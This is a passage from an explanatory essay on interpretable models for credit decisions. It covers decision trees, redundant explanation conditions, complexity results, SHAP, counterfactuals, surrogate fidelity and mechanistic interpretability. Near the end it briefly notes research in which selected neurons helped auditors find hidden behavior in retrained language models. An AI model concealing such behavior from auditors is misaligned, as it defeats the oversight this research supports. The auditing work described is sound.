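People can often supply useful combinations of variables when there is a theory or established practice to guide them. Lenders already use debt ratios, and they can add other combinations, such as the change in income since last year or the share of income that goes to rent. A large performance gap between a tree and a network on the same table suggests that a combination may be missing, but it doesn't show which one. In the quintic study, Crit8 came from knowledge of calculus, not from the network.

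Language models could help with this search. Sturm's method is in textbooks, so a model that knew the columns were polynomial coefficients could probably suggest it. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub didn't test this because they wanted to know whether models could find a rule from the numbers alone. In symbolic regression, Yao and colleagues found that a language model helped most when the fixed list of terms was incomplete, which is a similar situation. A lender can test each suggested feature on its own records and drop any that don't improve the tree.

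Concepts for images and text are harder to verify. Wang and Paschke's model assigned "orange streaks" to a kingfisher that had none. Stammer and colleagues' method can name its patterns automatically, but they recommend that a person check the names. They also warn that the method copies any misleading shortcut in the network it learns from. A person can at least review a few dozen concepts.

How a person can challenge a decision depends on whether a feature comes from arithmetic or from a network. An applicant can recalculate a debt ratio from two recorded amounts. If a language model reads the applicant's letter about an old debt and wrongly records that illness did not cause the debt, the applicant can't recalculate that feature but can point to the sentence in the letter that shows the error. A lender could make this easier by showing applicants the recorded concepts before the tree uses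 them and having a person settle any disagreement.

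## Checking that a model can be read and queried

Giving people a tree or formula and seeing what they can do with it tests its readability more directly than counting its leaves or symbols. Developers who call a model readable usually point to its size, which is easy to measure but doesn't show whether an applicant can use the model. Some questions, such as which of fifty possible changes would have led to approval, are too tedious to answer by hand, so it also matters whether a computer can answer them exactly.

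### User studies of trees, tables and rules

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues had 69 people, both beginners and data-mining experts, answer 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. In one task, participants used a tree to classify a case from a table of its feature values. Three other tasks, called "explain", "validate" and "discover", also required them to work out answers from a tree. Participants then rated trees for comprehensibility, singly and in pairs. The researchers recorded how long each answer took, whether it was correct and how difficult the participant found the question.

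The most important influence was question depth, Piltaver and colleagues' term for the depth of the deepest leaf a person must reach to answer the question. This fits Lipton's point that the path for one case may be short even in an enormous tree.

Piltaver and colleagues also propose measuring trees by a weighted sum of the depths of their leaves. If each leaf's weight is the share of applicants who reach it, the sum is the average number of questions per applicant. Suppose 40% of applicants leave the invented lender's tree after the first question, 40% after the second and 20% after the third. The average is 1.8 questions, compared with two for a tree with four leaves at depth two. This may explain a result that Babbar and colleagues cite from a 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues. Participants found trees with fewer leaves more interpretable, but among trees with the same number of leaves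 they favored the deeper ones.

The layout matters as well. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, gave business students trees, tables and lists of rules. The students had no experience with any of these. They had to classify cases, check whether a model agreed with a statement, and decide whether two models were equivalent. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the results favored tables in which each case matches exactly one row. A lender can turn any small tree into such a table without changing a single decision:

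| Late payments | Debt ratio | Income | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | any | any | refuse |
| 0 or 1 | at most 0.40 | any | approve |
| 0 or 1 | above 0.40 | at least 30,000 | approve |
| 0 or 1 | above 0.40 | below 30,000 | refuse |

In *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024) taught people to use decision trees to recognize patients who needed further tests for cancer. Comprehension correlated with characteristics of the tree, so the researchers trained a model to predict comprehension and used its predictions to select trees. On a second dataset, about Crohn's disease, selecting trees this way significantly improved both understanding and classification.

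### Seeing the model and catching its mistakes

People who can apply a model correctly may still fail to notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* by asking workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Half of the participants could see its coefficients, and the other half saw only its predictions. A separate group worked without a model.

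The final version of the study appeared in 2021 and covers 3,800 participants in several experiments. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely when doing so would have helped. People who could see the coefficients were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

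These participants had nothing at stake and no private knowledge of the apartments. A refused applicant knows their own income and is looking for a mistake, so the result may not apply to them. It seems more relevant to the employee reviewing the challenge, who also looks at a stranger's case with the model's answer on the screen. A lender could have reviewers check the applicant's record before seeing the model's calculation.

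Changing a model may teach people more than reading it. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) showed 43 participants a tree that imitated a neural network. Those who could edit the tree's rules, with or without automatic suggestions, understood the model better than those who could only read them. For a lender, the closest equivalent would be a web page where applicants can enter different values and see how the decision changes.

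Chen and colleagues also ran a preliminary study in which 14 people at a university wrote rules for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. Most preferred rules that made sense to them over the more accurate rules they had received as a guide. This is a problem for any test that only asks people whether an explanation is clear, because applicants might judge a reason by how sensible it sounds rather than whether it is correct.

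### One expert's view of formulas

There is much less evidence about formulas. *SRBench++* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2025) had symbolic regression programs forecast COVID-19 cases, hospitalizations and deaths in New York state two weeks ahead. An infectious-disease expert rated the best formula from each program from 1 to 5 for the statement "I trust this model". Of the eight programs, uDSR came first. The researchers describe its formula as a fairly simple and plausible linear model with one interaction.

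The only expert was a coauthor of the paper. Her rating screen showed each formula's accuracy, a simplicity score based on its length, and the name of the program, so her trust was not an independent judgment of the formula. The ranking combines her rating with accuracy and simplicity, so readers can't tell from it how often she trusted a longer formula more than a shorter one.

The better argument against relying on length is that a longer expression can be easier to understand. De Franca and colleagues give the example of f(g(h(x))), which has four symbols, and f(x) + h(x) × g(x), which has eight. In the longer one, a reader can study each function of x separately and then combine them. In the shorter one, x passes through three functions in turn. If f is a logarithm, g a sine and h a square, few people could say what happens when x rises from 2 to 3.

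De Franca and colleagues acknowledge that expert ratings also have problems. The expert first had to decide what she meant by an interpretable model, and she could not compare every pair of formulas. When new programs appear, other researchers can recompute a symbol count but not her judgment. A lender can still use length to rule out formulas that are obviously too long, but should have people read the few that remain.

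### How small is small enough

These studies support making trees smaller and paths shorter, but they don't establish a limit beyond which people stop understanding them. Piltaver and colleagues asked questions that required participants to read at most seven levels down in trees with up to 11 leaves. A lender whose tree is within this range can cite a study in which people worked with similar trees, while a lender with a larger tree has less evidence. Neither the depth limit of six that Billa and colleagues used nor PySR's default of 30 symbols comes from a test of comprehension.

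The participants in these studies were data miners, students, online workers and one epidemiologist. None had just been refused something by a lender, employer or public office. Real applicants may be more motivated, but they may also be anxious, unused to tables or reading in a second language. No limit for trees or formulas has been tested on them.

A lender can run its own test before using a model. It could recruit people similar to its applicants and give each one an invented case, with the recorded data and the refusal letter. Half of the records would contain a mistake. The participants would say what change would have led to approval, what the model would decide for a second case, and whether anything in the record was wrong. Some should receive a letter that states only the decision, to show how much the explanation adds.

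A small test can reveal a serious problem. If 80 of 100 people answer a question correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points. To compare two versions of a letter, the lender would need more people, about 300 for each version, to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 80%.

### Idle conditions in a tree's reasons

Even when people can read a tree perfectly, the path to a leaf can be a misleading explanation. The applicant from the invented example has one late payment, a debt ratio of 0.43 and an income of 28,000. Their path through the tree requires fewer than two late payments, a debt ratio above 0.40 and an income below 30,000. A letter that copied the path would list "fewer than two late payments" as a reason for refusal, but this condition makes no difference to the decision, because applicants with two or more late payments are also refused.

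A sufficient reason leaves such conditions out. Let f(x) be the decision for case x, and let S be a set of features. S is a sufficient reason for the decision if:

f(y) = f(x) for every possible case y that has the same values as x on the features in S

A sufficient reason S is minimal if removing any feature from it would leave it no longer sufficient. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, call a minimal sufficient reason a PI-explanation. For the applicant, the debt ratio and income together are a PI-explanation. The sample letter to this applicant, written to meet the GDPR's requirements, already left out the late payment.

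A program can find a minimal reason by trying to drop one condition at a time. After each removal, it checks whether the remaining conditions still rule out every leaf with the opposite decision:

1. Drop the late payments. The first approval leaf requires a debt ratio of at most 0.40 and the second requires an income of at least 30,000. The applicant meets neither requirement, so this condition can go.
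2. Drop the debt ratio. The first approval leaf is now possible, so this condition has to stay.
3. Drop the income. The second approval leaf is now possible, so this condition has to stay too.

Approvals in this tree can have the same fault. Someone with no late payments, a debt ratio of 0.50 and an income of 35,000 is approved at the third question. The path includes a debt ratio above 0.40, but the same person would also be approved with a lower ratio. Two of the tree's four paths therefore contain a condition that is unnecessary for the decision.

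Idle conditions can waste an applicant's effort. If the single late payment listed on the letter is a mistake, the applicant might spend weeks getting the record corrected, and the tree would still refuse the loan.

### When one reason is not enough

A decision can have several minimal reasons. Suppose another applicant has three late payments, a debt ratio of 0.43 and an income of 28,000. The tree refuses this applicant after the first question, so the late payments are the only reason on the path. But the debt ratio and income would also be sufficient without the late payments. If the applicant proves that two of the late payments are errors, the lender will correct the record and refuse again, for reasons the first letter didn't mention.

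*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) uses the fact that any set of changes that reverses a decision must include at least one feature from every minimal reason. So this applicant has to change the late payments and either the debt ratio or the income. Listing all the minimal changes is quick for a tree, because each leaf with the opposite decision provides at most one. If a lender includes them in its letter, the applicant can avoid seeking a correction that would not change the decision.

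### How common idle conditions are

Izza and colleagues trained decision trees on 67 public datasets with two programs. With Interpretable AI, a commercial program for optimal trees, they limited the depth to six, and an average of 32.1% of the paths in each tree contained at least one redundant feature. The average was 46.9% with ITI, which tends to build deeper trees.

On a lending dataset, the tree from Interpretable AI had 23 leaves, and 73% of its paths included features that weren't needed for the prediction. On average, a quarter of the features in such a path were unnecessary, and in the worst path half were. These paths covered 80% of all possible combinations of feature values, though the share of real applicants they cover may be different. On German credit data, 38% of the 13 paths had unnecessary features.

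Optimizing a tree for size doesn't prevent padded paths. Izza and colleagues examined published trees from GOSDT and its predecessor OSDT, and between 55% and 75% of the paths were padded with idle features. One tree, for the COMPAS data, had only five leaves, and three of its five paths were padded. They also checked 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications, and every tree had at least one padded path.

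For some rules, every decision tree has paths with more conditions than are needed to explain the decision. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has at least one of ten warning signs. A tree has to check the signs one after another. If an applicant has only the sign that the tree checks last, the path to refusal has ten conditions, nine of them for absent signs, even though the minimal reason is the one sign that is present.

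Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if that means giving short explanations. This seems too harsh for lending, because their own algorithms can remove the redundant conditions, taking 0.06 seconds on average to process an entire tree from Interpretable AI. A lender can run this step before writing to applicants. The finding is more of a problem for applicants who receive only the tree and have to work out the reason themselves.

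### Questions a computer can answer exactly

Finding a minimal reason is one of several questions an applicant might want a computer to answer. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared how hard such questions are for different models. They considered models with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output:

| Question | Decision tree | Weighted sum with a cutoff | Neural network |
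|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of features to change to reverse the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many possible cases with these feature values would the model approve? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

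No known method always solves NP-complete, coNP-complete, Σ₂ᵖ-complete or #P-complete problems in polynomial time, and most researchers believe that none exists.

For a tree, a program can find the smallest change by counting the conditions the applicant fails at each leaf with the opposite decision. The refused applicant fails one condition at each of the two approval leaves, so changing either the debt ratio or the income is enough. For a weighted sum, the program ranks the features by how strongly each pushes toward refusal and changes them in that order.

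In a network, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others, so this kind of ranking can fail and the program may have to try combinations of changes. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are about 17 trillion ways to change exactly ten of them. "Smallest" here means the fewest features changed, so a change to one feature could still mean doubling one's income.

The smallest sufficient reason is hard to find even for a tree. Dropping conditions one at a time produces a reason in which every condition is needed, but a shorter one may exist. For the applicant with three late payments, a program that starts with all three features and drops the late payments first will end up with the debt ratio and income, and miss the shorter reason, which is the late payments alone. This hardly matters for small trees, because a program can check every subset of features. A tree with eight leaves uses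 at most seven features, which have 128 subsets.

With a neural network, even checking a proposed reason is difficult. Suppose a lender says that an applicant's debt ratio and income were enough for the network to refuse a loan. The claim is false if the network would approve any application with the same two values, so confirming it means ruling out every possible counterexample. If the network is large, the applicant may have to take the claim on trust, whereas anyone with a copy of a decision tree could check such a claim about the tree in seconds.

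Answering the last question in the table shows how much a few features determine the model's output. For example, a tree might approve only 5% of all possible cases with a debt ratio above 0.40. This percentage treats all combinations of the other features as equally likely, so it isn't the share of real applicants who would be approved. Counting the approved cases is hard for weighted sums in the worst case, but it is fast when the weights are small whole numbers, as in many points-based credit scores. Barceló and colleagues prove that counting remains hard for neural networks even when the weights are small whole numbers.

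Applicants may also want to know what would not have helped, for instance that the lender would have refused them even if they had never paid late. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) examines how many features can change without changing the decision. This problem can again be solved in polynomial time for trees and weighted sums, but is NP-complete for networks.

These results concern the worst case. A particular network may be easy to analyze, as the invented one with three features is. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability, since most definitions refer to what people understand. Lenders that use large networks often rely on approximate methods such as SHAP, which gives each feature a share of the prediction but doesn't answer these questions exactly.

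### What can be computed for a formula

The lender's formula, r = 0.8 × late payments + 4 × (debt ratio)², shares much of what makes a weighted sum, the simplest kind of formula, easy to query. Each feature has its own term, and r rises with both features. To check whether late payments alone are a sufficient reason for refusal, one can set the debt ratio to its most favorable value, zero. With one late payment, r is then 0.8, below the limit of 1.5, so the reason is not sufficient. With two, r is 1.6, so the lender would refuse the applicant at any debt ratio.

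The refused applicant has one late payment and a ratio of 0.43, and neither is sufficient alone, so the minimal reason contains both. The lender can also solve the formula for the highest debt ratio that would have led to approval:

√((1.5 − 0.8) / 4) ≈ 0.418

This approach can fail when a formula multiplies features together or uses the same feature several times. With features that are 0 or 1, x × y equals 1 only if both are 1, and 1 − x swaps 0 and 1. A long formula built from these operations can represent any logical rule, so finding the smallest change can be as hard as it is for a network.

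Short formulas are usually easy to query because they have few features. A program can test a formula with two features on a grid of 1,000 values of each, which takes only a million calculations, but five features with 100 values of each would take 10 billion. A grid can also miss a narrow range in which the decision changes, especially if the formula contains sines or divides by something close to zero.

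De Franca and colleagues suggest that symbolic regression programs should supply partial derivatives along with the formula. A partial derivative measures how fast the result changes when one feature changes slightly. For the lender's formula, the derivative with respect to the debt ratio is 8 × debt ratio, or 3.44 for this applicant. Lowering the ratio by 0.01 therefore lowers the score by about 0.034 points. The applicant's score is 1.54 and needs to fall by about 0.04.

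## Explaining a neural network after the fact, and what that leaves out

If a neural network is clearly more accurate than any readable model on a lender's own records, the lender can keep the network and explain each decision with a separate method. In some kinds of work there may be little choice. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) points out that public agencies are starting to use large language models, which a decision tree cannot replace.

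### Dividing a score among the features with SHAP

To give each feature its share of the model's score, SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee introduced the method in 2017. Let v(J) be the model's average score when the features in the set J have the applicant's values and the other features take values from past applicants. If there are d features, the share of feature j is:

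Φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J and j) − v(J) ]

The sum covers every set J of features that leaves out j, and |J| is the number of features in J. With two features, J is either empty or contains the other feature, and both weights are 1/2. A feature's share is then the average of its effects when the program changes it first and when the program changes it second.

The invented network refuses a loan when its final sum, s, is above zero, and the refused applicant has a sum of 0.52. To keep the calculation to two features, suppose that everyone earns 28,000. Suppose also that one typical applicant, with no late payments and a debt ratio of 0.20, stands in for the average of past applicants. SHAP needs four runs of the network:

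| Late payments | Debt ratio | s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.82 |
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.88 |
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

The shares are:

late payment: ½ × (−0.88 + 0.82) + ½ × (0.52 − 0.25) ≈ 0.11

debt ratio: ½ × (0.25 + 0.82) + ½ × (0.52 + 0.88) ≈ 1.23

They add up to 1.34, the difference between this applicant and the typical one. The debt ratio clearly matters more, and a lender could say so in its letter.

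The applicant could easily misread the late payment's share of 0.11, though, because removing the late payment would lower the sum by 0.27. The share is smaller because it averages that effect with the effect for a person with a debt ratio of 0.20, for whom a late payment slightly improves the score. The shares also depend on the typical applicant used for comparison. If that applicant had a debt ratio of 0.35, the late payment's part of the total would rise from 8% to 22%, even though the network and the refused applicant would be the same.

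With 20 features there are about a million sets to consider, so programs usually estimate the shares.

### Searching for a change that would reverse the decision

A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that would have led to approval. The lender first has to decide how to compare changes in different features. Suppose it counts 0.10 of debt ratio as one unit and 10,000 of income as one unit. A simple search then works as follows:

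1. Generate many altered versions of the application.
2. Run the network on each and keep the ones it approves.
3. Take the approved version closest to the real application and move it closer still, until the network would refuse it again.

For the invented network, lowering the debt ratio to 0.36 is enough, at a distance of 0.7 units, and so is raising income to 36,000, at 0.8 units. Smaller changes to both, to a ratio of 0.39 and an income of 31,500, are also enough, at a distance of only about 0.5 units. If the lender chose different units, another option could be the closest, which would change the advice.

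With a large network, the search can't try every version of the application, so it returns an approved version without proving that it is the closest one. For example, it might report that an income of 60,000 would have led to approval. That is true, but the applicant could conclude that they need another 32,000 when another 8,000 would be enough.

### Training a tree to imitate the network

A surrogate tree is meant to explain the network as a whole. A lender runs the network on many applications and records its decisions, then trains a tree to predict those decisions rather than whether applicants repaid. The lender also measures the tree's fidelity, the share of new applications on which the tree and the network agree.

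A tree with 95% fidelity to the network reaches a different decision for one applicant in twenty, so the reasons it gives those applicants are for a decision the network didn't make. The lender can find these applicants by comparing the two outputs, but then has no reasons to offer them.

Overall fidelity can also hide where the tree and the network disagree. Suppose the network refuses 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants. A tree that approves everyone would have a fidelity of 90% and explain no refusals. If a tree has 95% fidelity and all 500 disagreements involve applicants the network refused, it fails for half of the people who most need an explanation. Lenders should measure fidelity separately for refused applicants.

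Even perfect fidelity doesn't show that the surrogate reaches its decisions the same way the network does. Suppose that everyone in the test data with two or more late payments also has a debt ratio above 0.60. The network might refuse these people because of the ratio, while the surrogate refuses them because of the late payments. Their decisions would match in every case. But the network would still refuse an applicant who proved that the late payments were a mistake, because it never used them. The surrogate in the quintic study matched its network on 98.9% of new polynomials, but its rule was mathematically wrong.

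Leonelli argues that someone who challenges a post-hoc explanation is challenging an approximation and not the model. This applies most clearly to surrogates, because a surrogate's explanation comes from a different model, whereas SHAP and counterfactual search run the network itself.

A lender whose surrogate tree is very faithful to the network should consider using the tree to make the decisions, because every applicant would then get the real reasons. When the two models disagree about a yes-or-no outcome, exactly one of them is right, so a tree with 95% fidelity can be at most five percentage points less accurate than the network. If they disagree on 500 of 10,000 applicants, and the network is right about 300 of those and the tree about 200, the tree is only one point less accurate.

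### When an explanation carries information

An applicant may receive correct SHAP shares and counterfactuals and still learn almost nothing about how the model treats other cases. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) turns this concern into a definition and proves when it applies.

They start with what the applicant already knows about the model, which they represent as a set F of possible models. For example, F could be all decision trees with at most three levels of questions. The decision and the explanation each narrow the set:

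- F_predict contains the models in F that give this applicant the same score as the real model.
- F_explain contains the models in F_predict for which the explanation would also be correct.

Suppose we draw some other cases at random and list every combination of scores that the models in each set could give them. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample, there is some chance that F_explain allows fewer combinations than F_predict. If the two sets allow the same combinations however many cases we draw, the explanation is uninformative, and the applicant knows no more about how those cases are treated than the decision alone revealed.

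This is a stricter test than asking whether the explanation rules out any model at all. Günther and colleagues illustrate the difference with gradients, which measure how fast the score changes when the features change slightly. A tree's score is constant within each leaf, so its gradient is almost always zero. Learning that the gradient is zero rules out trees with a threshold exactly at the applicant's values, but not any combination of scores for other people. For a linear model, by contrast, the gradient and the applicant's score determine the whole model.

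SHAP is uninformative if F contains arbitrarily deep decision trees. An applicant's SHAP shares depend only on the model's average score and its scores for cases that share at least one feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put each of the other sampled cases in its own tiny leaf, which contains no case that shares a value with the applicant. The tree can therefore give these sampled cases any scores without changing the applicant's SHAP shares. An applicant with shares of 0.11 and 1.23 can't use them to rule out any pattern of decisions for the next thousand applicants.

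A depth limit changes this, because a tree with at most K levels of questions has at most 2ᴷ leaves. If a sample is large enough, a tree may need all its leaves to give the sampled cases their scores, leaving none to match a given set of SHAP shares. The shares therefore rule out some combinations.

SHAP is uninformative even for models that add up one curve per feature, if each curve can be a tree of any depth. This result is more surprising, because SHAP seems ideal for these models. It returns the height of each curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height. An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.43 learns how high the debt-ratio curve is at 0.43, but the curve could have any height at 0.42.

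How useful a counterfactual is depends on whether the search has found the closest one. Günther and colleagues call the closest counterfactual "strong" and any other "weak". If the model could be any differentiable function (one with a well-defined slope everywhere), a weak counterfactual is uninformative, because the approved case could be surrounded by refusals. A large network can approximate practically any such function, so an applicant who knows only that the lender uses a large network learns little from a weak counterfactual.

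A weak counterfactual is more informative if the applicant also knows its score and a limit on the model's slope. For example, the applicant might be told that an income of 60,000, where s is −1.21, would have led to approval. The weights of the invented network imply that a change of 10,000 in income can never change s by more than 0.9. Income would have to move by at least 13,400 to bring s back to zero, so the network approves every income from 46,600 to 73,400. The applicant still doesn't learn that 36,000 is enough, but now knows a range of approved incomes instead of just one.

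A strong counterfactual is informative even without such a limit, because every case closer to the applicant must also be refused. The table also includes results for gradients and anchors. An anchor is a rule such as "income below 30,000 and debt ratio above 0.40", and its precision is the share of cases fitting the rule that get the same decision as the applicant.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
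|---|---|---|
| SHAP | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with a limited slope | a function whose slope is limited and changes at a limited rate |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | – | a tree of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any differentiable function | a tree of limited depth, or a function of limited slope if the lender reports the score |
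| Strong counterfactual | – | a tree of any depth, or any differentiable function |

These results favor a tree over a network only if the lender keeps the tree shallow and tells applicants how shallow it is. An applicant who gets SHAP shares from a tree of unknown size is no better off than one who gets them from a network. A lender that replaces its network with a tree of several hundred leaves and explains it with SHAP has gained nothing in this respect.

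Even when a tree is large, a program can still quickly find its strong counterfactuals and its sufficient reasons (anchors with a precision of 100%). But a lender gets this advantage only if it uses the tree's structure instead of treating the tree as another black box.

Collecting more explanations doesn't help either. Suppose a consumer group gathers 1,000 refusal letters that include SHAP shares. The group learns something from the 1,000 decisions, but Günther and colleagues prove that the shares add nothing to that if the model could be a decision tree of any depth.

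SHAP sometimes fails even for simple models. Günther and colleagues consider two features that always have the same value and a model whose score is constant within each square of a grid. SHAP mixes feature values from different people, so it runs the model on combinations that no real applicant has. A lender could change the model's scores for those combinations, and so change the share SHAP assigns to each feature, without changing any lending decision.

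### How far the proofs reach

The proofs concern what an applicant can rule out with certainty. They rely on trees with a tiny leaf around each of many cases, which ordinary training is unlikely to produce. Someone who assumes that the lender's model behaves sensibly may draw a conclusion from SHAP that is probably right. Günther and colleagues leave for future work the question of how much an explanation could reveal with high probability. For now, an applicant who relies on such a conclusion in a dispute can't prove it, and the lender can deny it.

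An "uninformative" explanation may be all an applicant needs to challenge a decision based on an incorrect record. A weak counterfactual gives the decision at one exact set of feature values, which a randomly drawn case will almost never have. But if those are the applicant's true values, the counterfactual shows that the correct record would have led to approval.

Günther and colleagues present informativeness as a minimum requirement, so an explanation can meet it and still be of no use to an applicant. Their results are limited to tabular data and don't directly cover networks that process text or images.

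### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues consider the same explanations from the position of a loan applicant who wants a decision overturned. They assume the applicant has correct intuitions about lending and notices that an explanation conflicts with them.

A counterfactual might show that the network refuses a loan applicant with an income of 28,000 but would approve the same applicant at 28,100. The applicant could reasonably argue that two people who differ so little should get the same decision. Even if that is right, the mistake may be the approval at 28,100, so the lender could accept the argument and still refuse the loan. The lender could also reply that some sharp limits are justified, such as the legal rule that allows an 18-year-old but not a 17-year-old to take out a loan.

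LIME, a method related to SHAP, runs the model on many slightly altered versions of a case and fits a weighted sum to the results. Suppose the weights imply that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval, which seems backwards. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the weighted sum fits well enough, the model's estimated probability must be wrong somewhere near that case. But the error could be too small to change any decision, or it could affect only people who ask for more money. For anchors, they prove only that the model makes a wrong decision somewhere near the case.

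For most people, most models make some errors on similar cases, so this is weak evidence. It doesn't show that this refusal was wrong, but it might persuade a lender to look at the case again, which would meet the lower standard that Huang and Grote set for a challenge.

Huang and Grote mention how uncertain the model is about the particular person, which is some of the more useful information even though it isn't an explanation. Disagreement among equally good models is one measure of this uncertainty. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, this disagreement is high when all the models put the applicant close to the cutoff or when their estimates are far apart. In the first case, the models largely agree that the applicant is borderline, while in the second, the data barely determine the estimate.

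*Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes an applicant who learns only that she has an "insufficient credit history". She can't check whether the reason is accurate or whether the lender treated similar applicants the same way. To challenge the decision, she needs not only an explanation but also access to evidence, somewhere to bring the challenge, a clear standard for deciding it and a remedy if she wins. She would still need these if the lender used a three-question decision tree. She could see from the tree which limit she missed, but that wouldn't oblige anyone to hear her case.

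### The case for explaining networks anyway

An explanation can be useful to developers even if it is uncertain. If SHAP attributes a large share of a prediction to a column that should be irrelevant, a developer can inspect the data and perhaps find an error. If there is no error, the developer has lost an hour. Günther and colleagues accept this use and object mainly to relying on such explanations where people expect them to be dependable, as in legal disputes.

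A lender could also strengthen its explanations by guaranteeing how stable the network is, as with the income range calculated above. Anyone can work out a slope limit from the weights of a three-unit network, but for a deep network, the limit that the lender can prove may be so high that the guaranteed range is tiny. Researchers can train networks to have a low slope limit, but the lender would have to check how much this reduces accuracy on its own data.

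People also explain their decisions poorly. Lipton pointed out that a loan officer may sincerely give a reason that had little to do with the decision. A network is easier to examine in one respect, because anyone with access can run it again with a different income and everything else the same, which nobody can do with an officer. The access that Freiesleben and colleagues want for applicants works as well for a network as for a tree, if the applicant knows which changes to try.

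An officer can consider facts that the network's features leave out, but involving both an officer and a network isn't always better for the applicant. Huang and Grote note that if an officer uses a network's recommendation to decide, the applicant also has to find out how the officer used it.

People's explanations of their own decisions are imperfect too, so it would be unfair to reject every network for that reason. But the comparison is a less convincing defense of a particular lender's network if a small tree would have been about as accurate.

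### Reading the network's own units

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's internal calculations rather than observing it from outside. The natural place to start is the individual neuron, but for years this looked hopeless because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that networks have more concepts to represent than neurons, so they use the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts and studied that model instead.

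In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for why neurons are hard to interpret, at least in the image network that supplied much of the early evidence. Almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret, but ordinary design improvements raised the share to at least 99% with the same size and training data. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job if their positive and negative outputs are counted separately.

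A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion about language models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One of their examples is a neuron that adds the name "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An earlier automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

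But a single output still involves many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them to make a model get one fact wrong, although most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how few neurons a model needs. In one language model, keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer for each piece of text raised prediction error by just 2.9%.

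inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this test on 23 models with the same permitted rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The largest model has so many more neurons, however, that the number it needs is about twenty times as high. Larger models may have neurons that are easy to name, but an account of any one output gets longer.

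This still doesn't give a refused applicant a reason they could use. A lender that labeled every active neuron would have hundreds of labels per layer, and a label such as "unpaid debts" doesn't show how much debt is too much or whether owing less would have changed the decision. The research also concerns language and image models, and a network trained on a credit table may have no such concepts to find. Unit A in the invented network, for example, would have no ordinary meaning.

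Researchers mostly have other uses in mind for interpretability. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. They also helped an auditor find hidden behavior in retrained models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully decomposing networks to detecting and investigating unwanted behavior.

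Auditing could help applicants indirectly. If a lender used a language model to read application letters, an auditor might find a neuron that responds to signs of an applicant's religion and test whether switching it off changes decisions. If it did, that would be evidence of discrimination affecting many people, which one applicant could hardly collect alone. Freiesleben and colleagues expect mechanistic interpretability to have the same limits as other explanations when applicants contest individual decisions, but they did not analyze it in detail.

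### Letting trees decide the easy cases

A lender can use different kinds of models for different applicants. The partially interpretable trees that Schwartz and colleagues applied to bird images pass their difficult cases to a network. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer, Rudin and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to a series of trees. Each leaf either gives an answer or passes its cases to the next tree, and the last tree can pass cases to an unreadable model. The main experiments used gradient-boosted trees for this final model, but a neural network would work the same way.

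The program looks for trees with a low value of:

cost = errors + η × (cases passed on) + τ × (number of questions)

The user sets η, the penalty for passing a case to the unreadable model, and τ, the penalty for a question. At each stage, the program trains the unreadable model and then a tree that can pass cases to it. Before the next stage, it gives less weight to cases the trees already decide, especially those unlike the ones passed on. It still keeps them in training because an unreadable model trained only on the few remaining cases could easily overfit.

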